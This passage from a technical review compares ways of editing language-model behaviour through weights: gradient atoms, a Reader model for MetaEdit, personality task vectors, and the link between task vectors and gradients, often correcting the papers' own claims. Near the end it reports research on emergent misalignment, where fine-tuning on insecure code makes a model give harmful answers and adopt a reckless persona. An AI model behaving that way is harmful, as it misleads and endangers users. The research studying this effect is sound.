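Of the 500 atoms, 43 had coherence above 0.1 and five had coherence above 0.5. Rosser read the top documents for the most coherent atoms and found short factual answers (0.725), grammar correction (0.672), yes-or-no questions (0.647), simple arithmetic (0.643) and sorting items into categories (0.614). The atoms grouped documents by the kind of response, regardless of subject. Some kinds were split across several atoms. Code appeared in five of the top 50 atoms and grammar correction in three.

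High coherence may partly reflect repeated words. Responses to yes-or-no questions share their target tokens, and near the output the backward signal depends mostly on the target. Lists share much less wording, and the atom for bulleted lists had a coherence of only 0.103. Rosser also notes that instruction data naturally produce atoms for task types, and that other training texts might produce different ones.

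### Turning lists on and off

To test whether the atoms change behaviour, Rosser chose five and wrote 100 questions for each. About 60 of these invited the behaviour and about 40 were neutral. Simple text patterns counted how often the behaviour appeared, for example at least two lines starting with a bullet. Each atom was tested at five strengths in both directions, and the table gives the highest and lowest rates over all ten edits:

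| Behaviour | Coherence | Unedited | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Starting with yes, no, true or false | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The effect on bulleted lists is far too large to be chance. The gains of one and five points could be chance, because with 100 questions a rate near 50% has a standard error of about five points, and these gains are the best of ten attempts. Coherence didn't predict the size of the effect. The atom for bulleted lists had one of the lowest coherence scores and the largest effect, while the yes-or-no atom scored six times as high and added only 12 points.

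By the paper's figures, only three of the five atoms suppressed their behaviour to near zero, although Rosser writes in the discussion that all five did. Numbered lists fell to 8%, and code fell only to 28%, two-thirds of its original rate.

A rate of 0% also does not prove that an edit removed only one habit, since a model that writes nonsense would produce no lists either. Rosser reports that strong edits with the yes-or-no atom made the model incoherent. After the edit that suppressed requests for missing input, the model answered incomplete instructions with "Okay." These observations are the only evidence on side effects, because Rosser did not test general text prediction or benchmark other abilities.

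The 94% figure suggests a side effect. Only about 60 of the questions invited a bulleted list, so roughly 34 of the 40 neutral ones must have received one too. The edit mostly makes the model use lists everywhere, rather than improving its sense of when to use one.

There is also reason to expect damage, because Rosser keeps only the top directions of the curvature estimate, which confines the atoms to the directions to which the model's predictions are most sensitive. CrispEdit excludes such directions to protect the model. The two methods estimate curvature on different texts, so the comparison isn't exact, but it makes the missing benchmarks more important.

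Rosser distinguishes atoms from gradient-informed SAEs such as g-SAE and GradSAE. Those methods use gradients to choose better features, but they still decompose activations. Atoms come from the gradients themselves and cover all layers at once, so they lead directly to a weight edit.

### Describing the behaviour in a sentence

With atoms, a person has to read documents to find out what each direction does. *Imprint Reader* (Chen, Lin and Shao, 2026) instead starts with a description of the desired behaviour. It trains a language model, the Reader, to describe in words what a weight change does, and then uses the gradient of that description to edit the original model.

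The training examples were made by fine-tuning a copy of Qwen3-14B on eight questions and answers that all conveyed one fact or demonstrated one habit. The resulting change in the weights, $\delta$, was added to the Reader, which began as another copy of Qwen3-14B. The Reader was then asked a general question, such as what it had just learned. The question contained no hint of the topic, so the Reader had to rely on $\delta$. Training adjusted the Reader's own weights, with $\delta$ held fixed, to make the correct description more likely. Some examples used no weight change or a random one, and the correct response was then to report nothing specific.

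The training set had 8,592 facts and 8,592 habits. Chen and colleagues tested the Reader on 100 new weight changes of each kind, with 100 attempts per change. At least one attempt was correct for 2% of the facts and 16% of the habits, so its reports are rarely reliable.

A second test shows that it does extract something specific from the weights. The correct description's loss per token was 0.223 lower with the matching weight change than with no change, and 0.097 lower with a change made for a different item of the same type. So nearly half of the benefit came from having any genuine weight change, and the rest came from having the matching one.

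The editing method, MetaEdit, needs only this loss and no generated report. Let $b$ be a statement of the desired change, for instance that an update made the model better at "defining intermediate goals, deriving each step, and checking every result". With $m$ for the general question and $\theta_R$ for the Reader's weights, the gradient is

$$g_b = \nabla_{\theta_R}\bigl[-\log p(b \mid m, \theta_R)\bigr]$$

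Adding a small $\delta$ to the Reader has the same effect as changing its weights by $\delta$, so $-g_b$ is the small weight change that the Reader would most readily describe as $b$. Because the Reader and the original model have the same layout, Chen and colleagues could subtract $0.35\,g_b$ from the original model's weights. They changed only 0.1% of the rows in its weight matrices, choosing rows where the gradient was large for the desired description but small for descriptions of no change or a random change.

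They compared this edit with a system prompt containing the description, and with a "broad" edit of the same size whose description was only of better performance at the task. MATH-500, like GSM8K, is a set of maths problems, and BFCL tests the use of software tools. The three middle columns count expressions of each kind per 1,000 tokens of mathematical reasoning. The BFCL edits used separate descriptions about tools.

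| Version | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Backtracking | Checking | Sub-goals | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 94.77% | 82.8% | 0.327 | 0.563 | 5.390 | 41.69% |
| Prompt | 94.84% | 82.6% | 0.350 | 0.704 | 5.740 | 42.75% |
| Broad edit | 94.24% | 82.8% | 0.508 | 0.583 | 5.667 | 43.68% |
| Detailed edit | 95.00% | 83.0% | 0.687 | 0.577 | 6.015 | 44.60% |

The gain in maths is negligible, at just one extra problem on MATH-500. The change in style is clearer, since expressions of backtracking doubled. But the description also included checking, which hardly increased, and the plain prompt did better on that. On BFCL, the broad edit achieved about two-thirds of the detailed edit's gain, so most of the improvement didn't depend on describing the behaviour precisely.

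Because the gradient comes from a sentence about the behaviour, an edit might only make the model more likely to claim that it checks its work. The increase in backtracking suggests that the model's behaviour changed as well as its claims. The cause of the increase is harder to establish, because these experiments include no random edit of the same size and no edit from the untrained model's gradient. Chen and colleagues also did not fine-tune a model on examples of the same habits for comparison.

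### Subtracting one model from another

Fine-tuning also gives a direction in weight space. A task vector is a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before, $\tau = \theta_{\text{after}} - \theta_{\text{before}}$. Researchers add multiples of this vector to a model's weights to strengthen a behaviour, and subtract them to weaken it. The fine-tuning examples can be whole conversations, so the method doesn't need a target word.

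In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) used this to control personality. They made ten vectors by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on dialogues that express a high or low level of one of five traits, such as extraversion. Adding a vector at strengths from 0.1 to 2 changed the matching trait steadily, with correlations above 0.9 between strength and score. Agreeableness ranged from 1.1 to 4.9 on a five-point scale. At strengths above 1, the model expressed a trait more strongly than the fine-tuned model did, and its ability to follow instructions stayed stable.

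Subtraction worked less well. If a vector held only the trait, subtracting the low-extraversion vector would make the model more extraverted. Sun and colleagues write that this is what happened, but their scores don't bear it out:

| Version | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| High-trait vector subtracted | 2.28 | 2.76 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
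| Low-trait vector subtracted | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 1.75 |

Subtracting any of the vectors lowered every score. The paper offers a good explanation, which is that all ten vectors share a component for talking like a person with feelings. Removing this component made the model answer personality questions with disclaimers about being an AI. The shared component is the same kind of problem as the pronoun and wording information in a single gradient, so a contrast should help here too. Subtracting the low-extraversion vector from the high-extraversion vector before editing the model would cancel much of what the two share.

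### Is a task vector just a gradient?

The mean contrast is one gradient step on the average logit gap, so it is already a task vector for very short training. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, prove more generally that after one epoch (one pass through the data) of full-batch gradient descent with step size $\eta$, the task vector is exactly $-\eta\nabla L$. This follows because a full-batch epoch is a single step. The more useful part of the paper covers longer training, where the task vector is a sum of gradients taken at successive steps.

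Two steps are enough to show what changes. Suppose the first step uses a batch of examples with gradient $g_1$ and the second a batch with gradient $g_2$, both measured at the starting weights. By the time of the second step the weights have moved by $-\eta g_1$, which changes the second gradient by about $-\eta H_2 g_1$, where $H_2$ is the curvature matrix for the second batch. The total change is

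$$\tau \approx -\eta\,(g_1 + g_2) + \eta^2 H_2\, g_1$$

The first term is the sum of gradients computed without moving the weights, as in a gradient feature. The second term corrects for the movement. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) points out that halving a task vector is therefore different from training with half the step size. Halving the vector halves both terms, whereas halving the step size divides the correction by four.

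How much the correction matters has to be measured. On image classification tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that the gradients from the first five epochs all had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the gradient from the first epoch. Combining models after one epoch of training on each task worked about as well as combining fully trained ones. But their proof doesn't cover small random batches or Adam, the usual training method for language models, and their bound on the error doesn't cover transformers.

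Fine-tuning a language model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, though the effect is usually much weaker when the same code is presented as teaching material. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) computed the first Adam step, which uses only the signs of the slopes, for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf used it to predict how far that step would shift the log-probability of a harmful answer relative to a harmless one for each group of test questions. The predictions correlated with the actual shifts at 0.77 to 0.80 at checkpoints up to 375 steps. Nadaf cautions that most of this correlation reflects how easily the answers to each group of questions shift under any training.

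The first step also favoured harmful answers slightly more for insecure code than for the teaching version. In freely written answers, the order was if anything reversed, with 1.8% to 5.2% harmful after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the teaching version. The gradient predicted the probabilities of fixed answers much better than it predicted what the model would write.

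Another of Nadaf's experiments suggests that a behaviour's direction in the activations can be a poor guide to its gradients. Nadaf found a set of activation directions linked to a reckless persona. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut harmful answers from 27.7% to zero, although the model also failed to learn the narrow task. Removing the same directions from the weight gradient made almost no difference (26.6% against 26.7%).

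### What a short fine-tune can't do

Fine-tuning is a strong alternative to gradient features for a behaviour that someone can name and demonstrate. It needs the same examples and a similar amount of computation per example. It also recalculates the gradient as the weights change, while a gradient feature extrapolates from one point. The task vector, which is the change in weights that fine-tuning produces, can also serve as a detector, because the dot product of a text's gradient and any direction in weight space gives a score.

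With the Reader, users don't have to collect examples for each new edit. But creating its training set took more than 17,000 small fine-tunes of 64 steps each, about 1.1 million steps in all, so training a Reader makes sense for many different edits but not for a single one.

Unlike fine-tuning, Gradient Atoms can uncover behaviours that nobody had thought to demonstrate. Once a behaviour has been found, though, fine-tuning may still be the better way to change it. To test this, one could fine-tune the model for a few steps on the 143 documents where Rosser's bulleted-list atom was active, adjust the strength until lists were as common as with the atom, and compare how often each version uses bullets where they aren't wanted.
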